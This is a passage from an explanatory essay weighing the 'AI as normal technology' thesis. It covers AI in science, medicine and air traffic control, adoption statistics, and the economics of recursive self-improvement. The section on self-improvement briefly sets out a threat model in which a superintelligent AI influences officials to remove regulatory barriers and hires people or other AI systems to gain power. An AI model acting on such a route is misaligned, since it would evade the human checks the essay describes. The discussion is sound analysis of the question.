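A later study in Nature, led by the sociologist James Evans, supports part of the argument. Infobae's *Los científicos que usan IA publican mucho más* (2026) reports that the researchers identified about 311,000 AI-assisted papers among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics almost 5% narrower. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the tools probably don't explain all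 of the career advantage. The data end in 2024 and cover decades of older AI methods, so they are weak evidence about today's agents.

Publishers also have more papers to check. According to *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in Science, checking AI-generated papers takes so much human effort that publishing is becoming slower and more expensive.

Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* argues the opposite, that science has been short of talented researchers and that AI agents will remove this limit if they can do research on their own. It cites an estimate that the expansion of American research lowered researchers' average ability by 37% to 53%, as less able people joined. AI could end the slowdown if a shortage of talent caused it, but millions of additional papers would make it worse if the cause was a shortage of scientists' attention. The cause may differ between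 fields. A laboratory can test whether an AI-designed enzyme works without persuading a whole discipline to read about it, but a new theory has little effect until other scientists understand it.

Narayanan and Kapoor want universities and funders to reward researchers for developing new theories, synthesizing results and detecting errors. Scientists have long complained about the pressure to publish, but hiring committees need to judge people within a few years, while the value of a discovery may take decades to become clear. Researchers would also learn to game any new measure. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI might force the change by making papers so easy to produce that counting them becomes useless.

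### Medicine: writing notes and making diagnoses

In American medicine, the same language model can be subject to very different rules depending on its task. An AI scribe drafts a doctor's notes from the conversation at an appointment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes most administrative and record-keeping software from the legal definition of a medical device, so a tool that only drafts notes generally does not need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration. The doctor is responsible for the notes and, having been at the appointment, can correct errors such as a wrong dose before signing them.

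Diagnosis is harder to check, because a missed cancer may go unnoticed for years. Software that analyses medical images counts as a medical device, and its maker generally needs authorisation for a specific use. The 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors, but only if the doctors can review the basis for its advice. This favours AI that helps a doctor decide over AI that decides alone.

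In malpractice cases, courts ask whether a doctor acted as a competent colleague would have, so blaming the computer is a poor defence. As AI improves, a doctor might also have to explain why she ignored a correct warning from an AI system.

These rules slow autonomous diagnosis without prohibiting it. In 2018, the Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. But its maker only had to test it for that disease. A general-purpose chatbot can discuss thousands of conditions, and testing it for each would be a huge task.

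The economist Luis Garicano, in Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, says that AI already performs routine diagnostic tasks perfectly. That claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence on reliability. Like Narayanan, Garicano still expects trials and approvals to limit the gains. Narayanan said in his keynote that regulation often prohibits productive uses of AI, in many cases for good reasons, and that it will have to change.

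The main reform for AI scribes would be to pay clinics in a way that does not depend on how detailed their notes are. This would avoid an arms race like the one between lawyers. If insurers pay more for visits that look complicated on paper, a clinic can use an AI scribe to justify higher charges, and the insurer can use AI to dispute them. Clinics that profit from detailed notes would probably object to the reform.

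With AI, nurses might be able to diagnose many more conditions, but legislators would have to permit it and decide whether the nurse, the hospital or the software company is liable for mistakes. The nurse practitioner is a precedent that Curl and colleagues take from the economist David Autor. In the 1960s, nurses and doctors created training programmes for this new profession and persuaded the American Medical Association to accept it. With AI, doctors' groups would probably oppose giving up diagnostic work, and software companies would oppose taking on the liability.

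### Air traffic control: decades of failed modernisation

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives air traffic control as an example of a stuck institution. The system handles up to 45,000 flights a day. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been trying to modernise it since the 1980s, with limited results, according to *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO. In 2024, GAO found that over 75% of the FAA's 138 systems were unsustainable or potentially so. AVweb's *ATC Summit Features AI Push, Flags Modernization Funding Gap* (2026) reports that many facilities still track flights on strips of paper and that the transportation secretary compared the software to Windows 95.

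In July 2025, Congress provided $12.5 billion for a much faster overhaul. By May 2026, the FAA had replaced 2,560 of its 5,170 old copper connections with fibre optic cables. This suggests that some of the delay came from a lack of money and political attention, and that such delays can end suddenly.

Other parts are going less well. GAO found 11,389 separate project schedules and no master schedule to coordinate them. The FAA also had no estimate of the full cost. By September, it had completed only 1.6% of its radar installations, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Radar System Upgrade Schedule Slips Two Months*. Officials were reportedly considering a smaller role for the company managing the project, eight months after giving it a $1.5 billion contract (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor*).

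The FAA already has a use for AI. It has built simulations of American airspace from over 20 years of data and hopes to use them to prevent conflicts between flights before the planes take off. But FedScoop's *FAA tech teams to partner with AI vendors on customized ATC software* (2026) reported in April that Congress had not funded the software. The FAA wanted about $20 billion more and the White House had proposed $4 billion, a gap that a better AI model would not close.

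Reliable funding over several years, a full cost estimate and a single schedule would help the FAA's air traffic control overhaul most. Members of Congress might resist committing so much money so far ahead, especially after decades of disappointing results. Staffing is another constraint. CNA's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul management contract worth $1.5 billion* reports that the agency is about 3,500 controllers short of its target and that many controllers already work six-day weeks. They would have to learn the new systems while keeping the old ones running.

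### Who would bear the costs

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's harms to resemble those of earlier technologies, chiefly inequality. One form is unequal access to AI tools. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Tech Opens Potential for Affordable Legal Help*, a former law firm leader warns that expensive tools could widen the gap between rich clients and everyone else. If winning a case depends on having better tools than the other side, a poorer client's chances could fall even if their own AI improves.

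Opportunities to learn are also unequal. Junior lawyers develop judgement partly by doing routine work, the work AI takes over first. Narayanan said in his keynote that he spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and ways of working with AI, which is easier for a professor to arrange than for a parent with two jobs.

Slow change would protect some workers. If people stay in an occupation for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, employers could stop hiring and halve the workforce in 20 years through retirement, without dismissing anyone. The harm would fall instead on young people who had hoped to enter the occupation. Rapid change is harsher on workers. David Autor's research on the surge of Chinese imports into the United States found lasting harm where people lost career jobs or towns lost important industries, as he explains in Persuasion's *David Autor on the Scars That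 Money Can’t Heal*.

Narayanan thinks ordinary policies, such as helping people learn new skills, can work if change takes decades. He opposes some technology leaders' proposal to plan for mass unemployment with a universal basic income. But he told Persuasion that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to respond to social media. Retraining would help few people if it arrived that late.

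### Should anyone accept "normal"?

Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, thinks the word "normal" makes AI sound too acceptable, whereas critics who expect superintelligence think it makes AI sound too weak. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), she notes that Narayanan and Kapoor earlier wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil*. She doubts that AI has started to work as advertised since then and suggests that people may just have grown used to the false claims.

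Watters also objects that the word "normal" presents AI as part of an inevitable march of progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied how corporate and military interests shaped factory automation in post-war America. Noble argued that engineers are not neutral agents of progress, because they depend on the approval of owners and government agencies. On this view, calling AI normal obscures who decides what it does and who benefits from it.

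Watters admits that her reading of Narayanan and Kapoor may be ungenerous, and it is unfair in places, since they never meant "normal" as mundane or inevitable. But her point about power exposes a gap in their account of work. The promise that people will stay in control of AI is little comfort to workers if their employers set the goals. Narayanan and Unger partly address this by calling for a different research agenda, though their proposal still relies on companies and researchers to change what they do.

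Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology studies, said in November 2026 that he found people's adoption of generative AI so normal that it was boring. He published his remarks in his newsletter, How to Think About Technology, as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026). He describes adoption as a social process of spreading information and learning, in which hype encourages people to experiment, early adopters show others what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to use. He says people ultimately trust their own experience and put away products that disappoint them.

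Vinsel and Watters disagree about whether AI is useful, but much of what they say is compatible. Vinsel describes how people adopt tools when they have a choice, and adds that when managers impose a tool, the managers are the ones adopting it. Watters is most concerned with who has that choice. A historian can try AI on an archive and abandon it if it doesn't help, but a teacher whose school has bought an AI tutor may have to keep using it. The usage figures would look much the same as if the teacher had chosen it.

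## The case that AI is unlike earlier technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor's critics think electricity is the wrong precedent because AI, unlike a motor, can help people learn to use it, work as thousands of copies in one company, and do research that leads to better AI. The last ability matters most because it could weaken many of the limits that the normal technology thesis relies on. In 2026, AI was clearly speeding up some work inside AI companies, but the most careful estimate suggested that AI progress was not yet self-reinforcing.

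The fullest statement of the case is the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to the essay, by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander and the AI 2027 team. They expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and afterwards to be able to do most of what Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't. A separate paper, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about the labour market of 2035, but argues that AI is still unlike any earlier technology because it does the thinking that others only helped people do.

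The same essay objects to any reasoning from precedent. Most past predictions of a break with history were wrong, but if that were enough to rule out a new one, no change could ever be larger than the ones before it. The objection is fair, but it gives no reason to expect AI to be the exception, so the case depends on what AI can do that earlier technologies could not.

### Adoption without the institution

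A hospital that bought a sepsis predictor in the 2010s had to hold meetings, sign an expensive contract, hire people to connect the software, and train its doctors. A doctor today can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask whether anything is missing, without involving the hospital. AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, but that the most aggressive users will determine how quickly AI is adopted. Because a language model is general and somewhat humanlike, a politician can consult it as she would a staff member, without anyone redesigning her job first.

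Alexander and his co-authors cite a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year, and another in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the 12% that the American Medical Association found. The surveys probably covered different doctors or different uses, and neither is a good measure of how much medicine has changed.

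The AI 2027 scenario depends on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military, and hardly at all on adoption by hospitals. The reply cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million of contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025.

More capable AI could also do some of the work of adoption. An agent could connect a sepsis predictor to the hospital's records, draft a new rota and answer the nurses' questions. But it could not decide who is liable for a missed case. A doctor who consults ChatGPT still works under the same rules as before, so her use of it is early adoption and not yet adaptation. Aggressive adopters can push others to move faster in open markets such as software, or where they make decisions for everyone else, as in government, but a bold doctor cannot do this in a cautious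 hospital.

The AI 2027 team also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so the decades that developers needed may reflect how inefficiently their systems learned rather than a fixed limit on learning to drive. If AI came to learn as much from each mile as a person does, it would need far fewer miles on public roads. A reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles commented under the reply that learners may be reusing abilities that evolution gave them, such as balance, that an AI would have to learn from scratch. That may be why machines learn slowly, but it doesn't show that they always will. More efficient learning would weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits, though it would do less to speed up clinical trials.

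### Workers that a company can copy

Training a surgeon takes more than a decade and produces one surgeon, whereas a developer that has trained an AI model can run as many copies as its chips allow. People can also copy a spreadsheet program for almost nothing, but somebody has to operate each copy, while an AI agent can work through a task by itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes a thought experiment in which a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann work together at machine speed.

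Companies already run AI agents in large numbers. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* That comes to about 720,000 agent-hours a day, the hours of 90,000 people working eight-hour shifts. No company could recruit that many AI engineers at any salary. But an hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than a person's, so the figure is a poor measure of output.

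The copies need chips to run on and people to check what they produce. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. This is the weak-link problem again, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic nevertheless describes a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Each employee would be responsible for the work of 100 to 1,000 people and could not check most of it. Either AI would have to check the rest, or the company would have to accept more mistakes.

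Copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so a thousand copies may all miss something that one of a thousand human researchers, each with a different education, might notice. Running more copies therefore helps most with work that people can divide into separate pieces and check easily.

### How AI could improve AI

AI companies employ researchers to find better algorithms, which let them train an equally capable model with less computation. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company's existing chips can do the work of twice as many. The company can then train a more capable model, which may help find the next improvement. In recursive self-improvement, AI does so much of this research that the cycle can continue with little or no human help.

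The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why it might not. Each improvement uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas may be harder to find. Even if AI did all the research, progress could slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI's ability to find them.

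Let r be the number of times AI's efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. Suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling its efficiency doubles the research effort, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then leads to r more doublings. If r is greater than 1, progress speeds up without any new people or chips. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady exponential pace, and if r is less than 1, it slows.

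If twice as many researchers also make progress twice as fast at any given moment, then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

When r is 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That is physically impossible, so r would have to fall at some point. But efficiency could grow enormously before then, and a few years of such growth might be enough to vindicate AI 2027.

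*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold, which it calls a reproduction number, after epidemiologists' term for how many people each patient infects. It points out that a system can cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, just as an epidemic begins with a handful of cases. Rapid progress can also happen below the threshold, for example because companies keep buying chips. The shape of a benchmark curve is therefore poor evidence of whether AI has begun to improve itself.

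### When chips or experiments run short

The condition that r must exceed 1 assumes that nothing else is scarce. In practice, researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments and similar work.

Suppose that a company's supply of experiments is fixed, so that doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research effort by only 2^s, where s is between 0 and 1. Progress then speeds up only if

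r × s > 1

If s is one third, r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. With r at 2, the doublings that took 12, 8.5 and 6 months in the table would take 12, 13.5 and 15 months. Progress would slow down because of the shortage of experiments, even though the AI researchers are just as good.

The effect is more severe if every idea needs its own experiment. A laboratory with chips for ten experiments a day will run ten a day whether it has a hundred AI researchers or a million, so s falls towards zero as the number of researchers grows. The researchers might compensate by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. How well extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments is perhaps the most important unknown in the argument. Whitfill and Wu, two of the paper's co-authors, had earlier tried to estimate this, but their results were inconclusive.

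A fixed supply of chips for training could also stop the loop. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. The loop would then stall until more chips were available. In one study they cite, pretraining efficiency improved by 2.5 times a year for the largest models and only 1.5 times for small ones, which suggests that real algorithms are a little like this. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have the chips for them. If chips ran short, they might look for other kinds.

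Revenue from better AI can pay for more chips, but this second loop is slower and depends on factories, power stations and public consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI might also accelerate only part of the research. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are very likely. They expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, as when engineers try to make a model run faster, and less with choosing a new design. This narrow acceleration could produce remarkable advances in software and mathematics while the rest of the economy changed little, an outcome neither side has described very clearly.

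### What the concession does to the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor originally wrote that AI's effects would be slow "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because benefits and harms come mostly from deployment. They also doubted that progress in methods would speed up much. AI researchers tend to cluster around popular ideas, and an analysis of over a billion citations had found that it is hard for new ideas to gain attention in crowded fields. They expected AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement began.

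AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, but points out that a smooth curve can still be very steep. That seems right, so calling progress "gradual" does little to distinguish the two views. The two sides disagree about how fast progress will be and what effects it will have outside the laboratory.

The later concession, that Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, fits poorly with their original argument. If slow deployment protected society however fast methods improved, self-improvement would be no threat to the thesis. To grant that it is a threat is to accept that capable enough AI might weaken some of the barriers outside its own design. The thesis then depends on two separate judgements, which simple arithmetic can keep apart:

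chance that the thesis holds = (1 − p) × a + p × b

Here p is the chance of recursive self-improvement, a is the chance that AI's effects stay slow and under human control without it, and b is the same chance with it. Someone who puts p at 20%, a at 90% and b at 50% should give the thesis an 82% chance. Someone who agrees about a but puts p at 80% and b at 10% should give it 26%. The numbers are invented, but people can reach opposite conclusions in this way even if they agree about hospitals, factories and the history of electricity.

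Evidence from inside AI companies bears on p, but almost no evidence bears directly on b, because nobody has seen what a self-improving AI would do. Alexander and his co-authors think that a superintelligent system could overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that intelligence alone does not bring power, since people also need courage and goals. It replies that computers don't need courage, will get goals from people, and can hire both people and other AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better design does not remove obstacles that lie outside the system. A regulator can still refuse a licence, but only if the people in charge want to refuse and notice what they are being asked to permit.

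Barriers to adoption are lowest inside AI companies, where self-improvement would begin. An AI company needs no regulator's approval to use its own coding agent, its staff are expert users, and it can reorganise its work whenever it likes. Narayanan and Kapoor's usual examples, such as medicine, are therefore weak evidence about p. Their general argument is stronger, because chips, electricity and the time that experiments take also lie outside the model's design and could slow self-improvement as trials slow a new drug. This seems a better reason to doubt an intelligence explosion than the complaint that researchers herd around the same ideas.

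### What the AI companies reported in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) stated that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Fortune (2026) reported two of Anthropic's own figures from it: Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. An eightfold increase in code doesn't mean an eightfold increase in progress, because AI can write long programs where short ones would do, and somebody has to review them.

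Another of Anthropic's tests, which is closer to research, compared the decisions researchers made in AI projects with those Claude would have made. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the decisions of a model called Mythos Preview were better than the researchers' 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" refers to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above level 3, at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None had reached level 5, at which AI would find the problem, solve it and put the solution into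 use by itself.

Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, including Slack messages, into categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Claude was therefore assessing its own work, and no outsider has published a check. The jump may also exaggerate the change, because if many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a small improvement would have moved them all to level 4 at once. The index is good evidence of the direction of change but only weak evidence of its size, and it doesn't measure whether Anthropic's models were improving any faster.

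OpenAI is also trying to automate research, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI probably wouldn't devote so much computing to agents it thought useless, but the figure doesn't measure how much they contributed to its research.

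### Two papers that the original authors rejected

Independent evidence on whether AI can do open-ended research is scarce, because in most tests an agent tries to improve a score that a computer can calculate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set an agent a task closer to a researcher's job. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so it could not look up the answers. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credits for experiments, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

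Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agent, did all the engineering without help. Both papers still clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agent proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, but abandoned them after testing on small or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of its budget, although its instructions encouraged it to use the rest. It sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections the authors later made, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. It also ignored the paper's length limits.

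These are failures of judgement more than of knowledge, and judgement is the part of research that companies still leave to people. Running more copies of the AI would not obviously fix them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan were both on the team, and the result suits their views, although they released reviews and logs so that others could check. Both companies have since released stronger models, and the team planned to repeat the test on some of them. The study shows that in mid-2026 a company could not simply hand a leading model a research question and expect a good paper a week later, but it is little evidence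 about what models will be able to do in 2027.

Agents do much better when the goal is to improve a number. For example, they have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models. The contrast fits Cunningham and colleagues' suggestion that AI may accelerate the parts of research that a computer can check while the rest lags behind.

### Is the loop feeding on itself yet?

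Cunningham and colleagues also tried to work out whether AI had crossed the threshold. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year. In Epoch's data, multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, and they assumed that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must multiply research effort by about 2.7, which means each point must increase it by roughly 15%.

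To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. A year later, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold of 15%. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

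Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be about 4% per point. Engineers' productivity gains also overstate the effect on research, because research needs chips as well as people.

Other assumptions could reverse the result. The 9% is an average over more than a year. If nearly all of a fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, well above the threshold. The threshold also depends heavily on r. The paper cites an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when improvements at every stage of training are included. If research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% estimate. Another study found 2.5-fold growth for pretraining the largest models, which would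 raise the threshold to 18%. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and think the gain per point has been increasing, so a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future would not contradict the calculation.

Forecasts differ as much as the estimates do. In August 2025, METR asked experts and forecasters with outstanding records how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the forecasters' was 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that, by the end of 2028, an AI model was at least 60% likely to have trained the next one entirely by itself. His forecast could be compatible with the lower ones, because an AI could build its successor without help and progress might still not speed up if good ideas became scarce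 or experiments remained slow.

AI companies could narrow the uncertainty without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of the companies' research budgets is spent running AI researchers. They suggest that companies could at least ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

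## How fast AI is spreading and whether output shows it

In the spring of 2026, 62% of American adults under 65 used generative AI, but workers used it for only about 6% of working hours. People who think AI is spreading unusually fast tend to quote the share of people who use it, while Narayanan and Kapoor prefer figures on how much people use it. American productivity growth has also risen, but the rise began before most firms used AI, and AI probably accounts for only a small part of it.

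### The chart of 100 million users

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and a widely shared chart shows how much longer other services took. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this comparison may be the most misleading evidence of rapid adoption. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter grew slowly at first because they were of little use until people's friends joined. Spotify was initially invitation-only, and Netflix charged a subscription and launched with a limited choice of films. Pokémon Go and Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, but Threads later disappointed.

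The chart also stops after two months. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently only doubled its users, to 200 million. More importantly, two months is too short for people to change how they work, which is the slow part of diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather know how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. In the American Medical Association survey, for instance, a majority of doctors reported using AI, but that includes doctors who use it to transcribe dictated notes.

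Narayanan and Kapoor reported that under 1% of ChatGPT users chose a "thinking" model on a given day. That figure went out of date when GPT-5 was released, though they do not say how much use rose. They were right that access had not led to use, but some barriers to use come from product design, and a company can remove those quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI adoption feels faster than in earlier waves of technology, and that they were wrong to dismiss the feeling as a cognitive bias. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait until they could afford a computer, and many learned to use it at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people have to decide immediately whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think removing the wait has sped up diffusion only slightly.

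### AI, the PC and the internet at the same age

The best test of that claim is Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 and measured each technology's age from its first mass-market product, which for generative AI was ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) report the study's early results, which show that 39.4% of adults used generative AI after two years, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for personal computers after three.

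At work, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the PC. In late 2024, 27% of employed people had used it for their job in the previous week, and 10% used it every workday.

AI's lead over the PC outside work is partly due to cost, since people could use ChatGPT for free on a phone or computer they already owned. But most office workers also had a suitable computer, and AI had no lead over the PC at work. This suggests that access to the technology was not the main obstacle to adoption at work, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

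The comparison is limited because it counts users rather than hours of use, and because an earlier starting date would make any of the three technologies look slower. The same team has since raised its estimate of the share of adults who used generative AI in August 2024 from 39.4% to 45%. Either figure is about twice the internet's, so the finding about overall use seems sound.

### Widespread but shallow use

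Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the survey team, reports that 62% of adults used generative AI in May 2026, up from 45% in August 2024. Over the same 21 months, use on the job grew from 33% of workers to 45%. Those increases average about ten percentage points a year for all use and seven for work.

The team also asked nearly 14,000 workers which tasks they used AI for. Each respondent saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation, according to a Labor Department database, and marked the ones they did and the ones AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But more than half of the people doing a task used AI for it in fewer than 3% of tasks, and the share never reached 70%. In the occupations with the most AI use, nearly all workers use it, but for different parts of the job.

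Common predictions of which jobs AI can help with explained about half of the variation in AI use between occupations. They implied that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8% did, probably because of privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Special education teachers (70.9%) and laundry workers (49%) used it about twice as much as predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor expect external limits such as privacy rules to slow AI, but the laundry workers' use of it shows that people also find uses nobody planned for.

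Age, education and sex explained little about which people used AI for more of their tasks. Experience mattered more, and those who had used AI for at least six months used it for more tasks. This fits a learning curve, which implies that use will deepen as recent adopters gain experience, even if the models stay the same. But enthusiasts may both start earlier and use AI more, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

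The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* uses the same survey to measure the share of all work hours assisted by AI, which rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The survey team's data series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* by Bick, Blandin and Deming, estimates how much time this saves.

Recent estimates of the share of firms using AI differ by more than a factor of ten, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). The results depend heavily on which firms are surveyed and what counts as use. In February 2024, the US Census Bureau found that only 5% of businesses used AI, but weighting them by number of employees raised the figure to 9%, because larger firms were more likely to use it. McKinsey estimated in 2025 that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of the business, which would include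 a company where only the marketing department used a chatbot.

The Census figure had reached 18% by the end of 2025. But *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) notes that the bureau changed its method late that year, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 5%. Under the old method, the adoption rate rose by 68%, from a low base, in the year to September 2025. Use is also uneven. Goldman Sachs found from Census data that 60% of computing and web hosting firms used AI (Fortune, 2026).

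| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who use generative AI | 62% (May 2026) | 45% (August 2024) | Equitable Growth |
| US workers who use it for their jobs | 45% (May 2026) | 33% (August 2024) | Equitable Growth |
| US workers who used it for work last week | 39.2% (Q2 2026) | 28.2% (Q3 2024) | The FRED Blog |
| US work hours that AI assists | 6.3% (Q2 2026) | 4.1% (late 2024) | The FRED Blog |
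| US work hours that AI saves | 2.2% (Q2 2026) | 1.4% (Q4 2024) | Bick and colleagues |
| US firms that use AI, Census Bureau | 18% (December 2025) | Not comparable | Allen |
| Firms that use AI, executive survey in four countries | 69% (November 2025 to January 2026) | None | Yotzov and colleagues |

### From hours saved to economic output

The figures for working time allow a rough estimate of what AI adds to the economy:

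gain = share of workers using AI × share of their hours that AI saves

Bick and colleagues ask people who used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. For the second quarter of 2026, the answers add up to 2.17% of all work hours. Since 39.2% of workers had used AI that week, the average user saved about 5.5% of their time, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week:

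0.392 × (2.2 / 40) = 0.022

If people spent the saved time on equally productive work, the economy would produce about 2.2% more with the same hours. This is the total gain since generative AI appeared, not an annual one. The share of hours saved rose by 0.76 percentage points in the six quarters after late 2024, so AI would have added about half a point a year to productivity growth. The share rose by close to zero in the latest quarter, but one quarter is too short to show that the increase has stalled.

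In his slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan estimated at most 0.875%, based on 3.5% of work hours. With today's 6.3% of work hours, the same method gives about 1.6%, which is still modest but nearly twice as much.

The real gain could be smaller than 2.2%. People may misjudge the time they save or spend it on longer breaks, and a report finished a day early may still wait a week for approval. The gain could also be larger, because AI use is most common in well-paid professions, where an hour saved is worth more than average. The survey also doesn't measure improvements in quality or work that software does without an employee using it.

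The average saving of 2.2 hours hides large differences between people. ITIF (2025) reports that in November 2024, 20.5% of people who had used AI in the past week said it saved them at least four hours. A minority of heavy users could therefore account for much of the total time saved. They may well also be the people who say AI has transformed their work.

### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Central banks ran most of the surveys, and the executives were unpaid, which reduces the risk of people posing as executives for money. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had made no difference to their firm's sales per employee over the past three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly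 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and also found little evidence of overall job losses in the near term.

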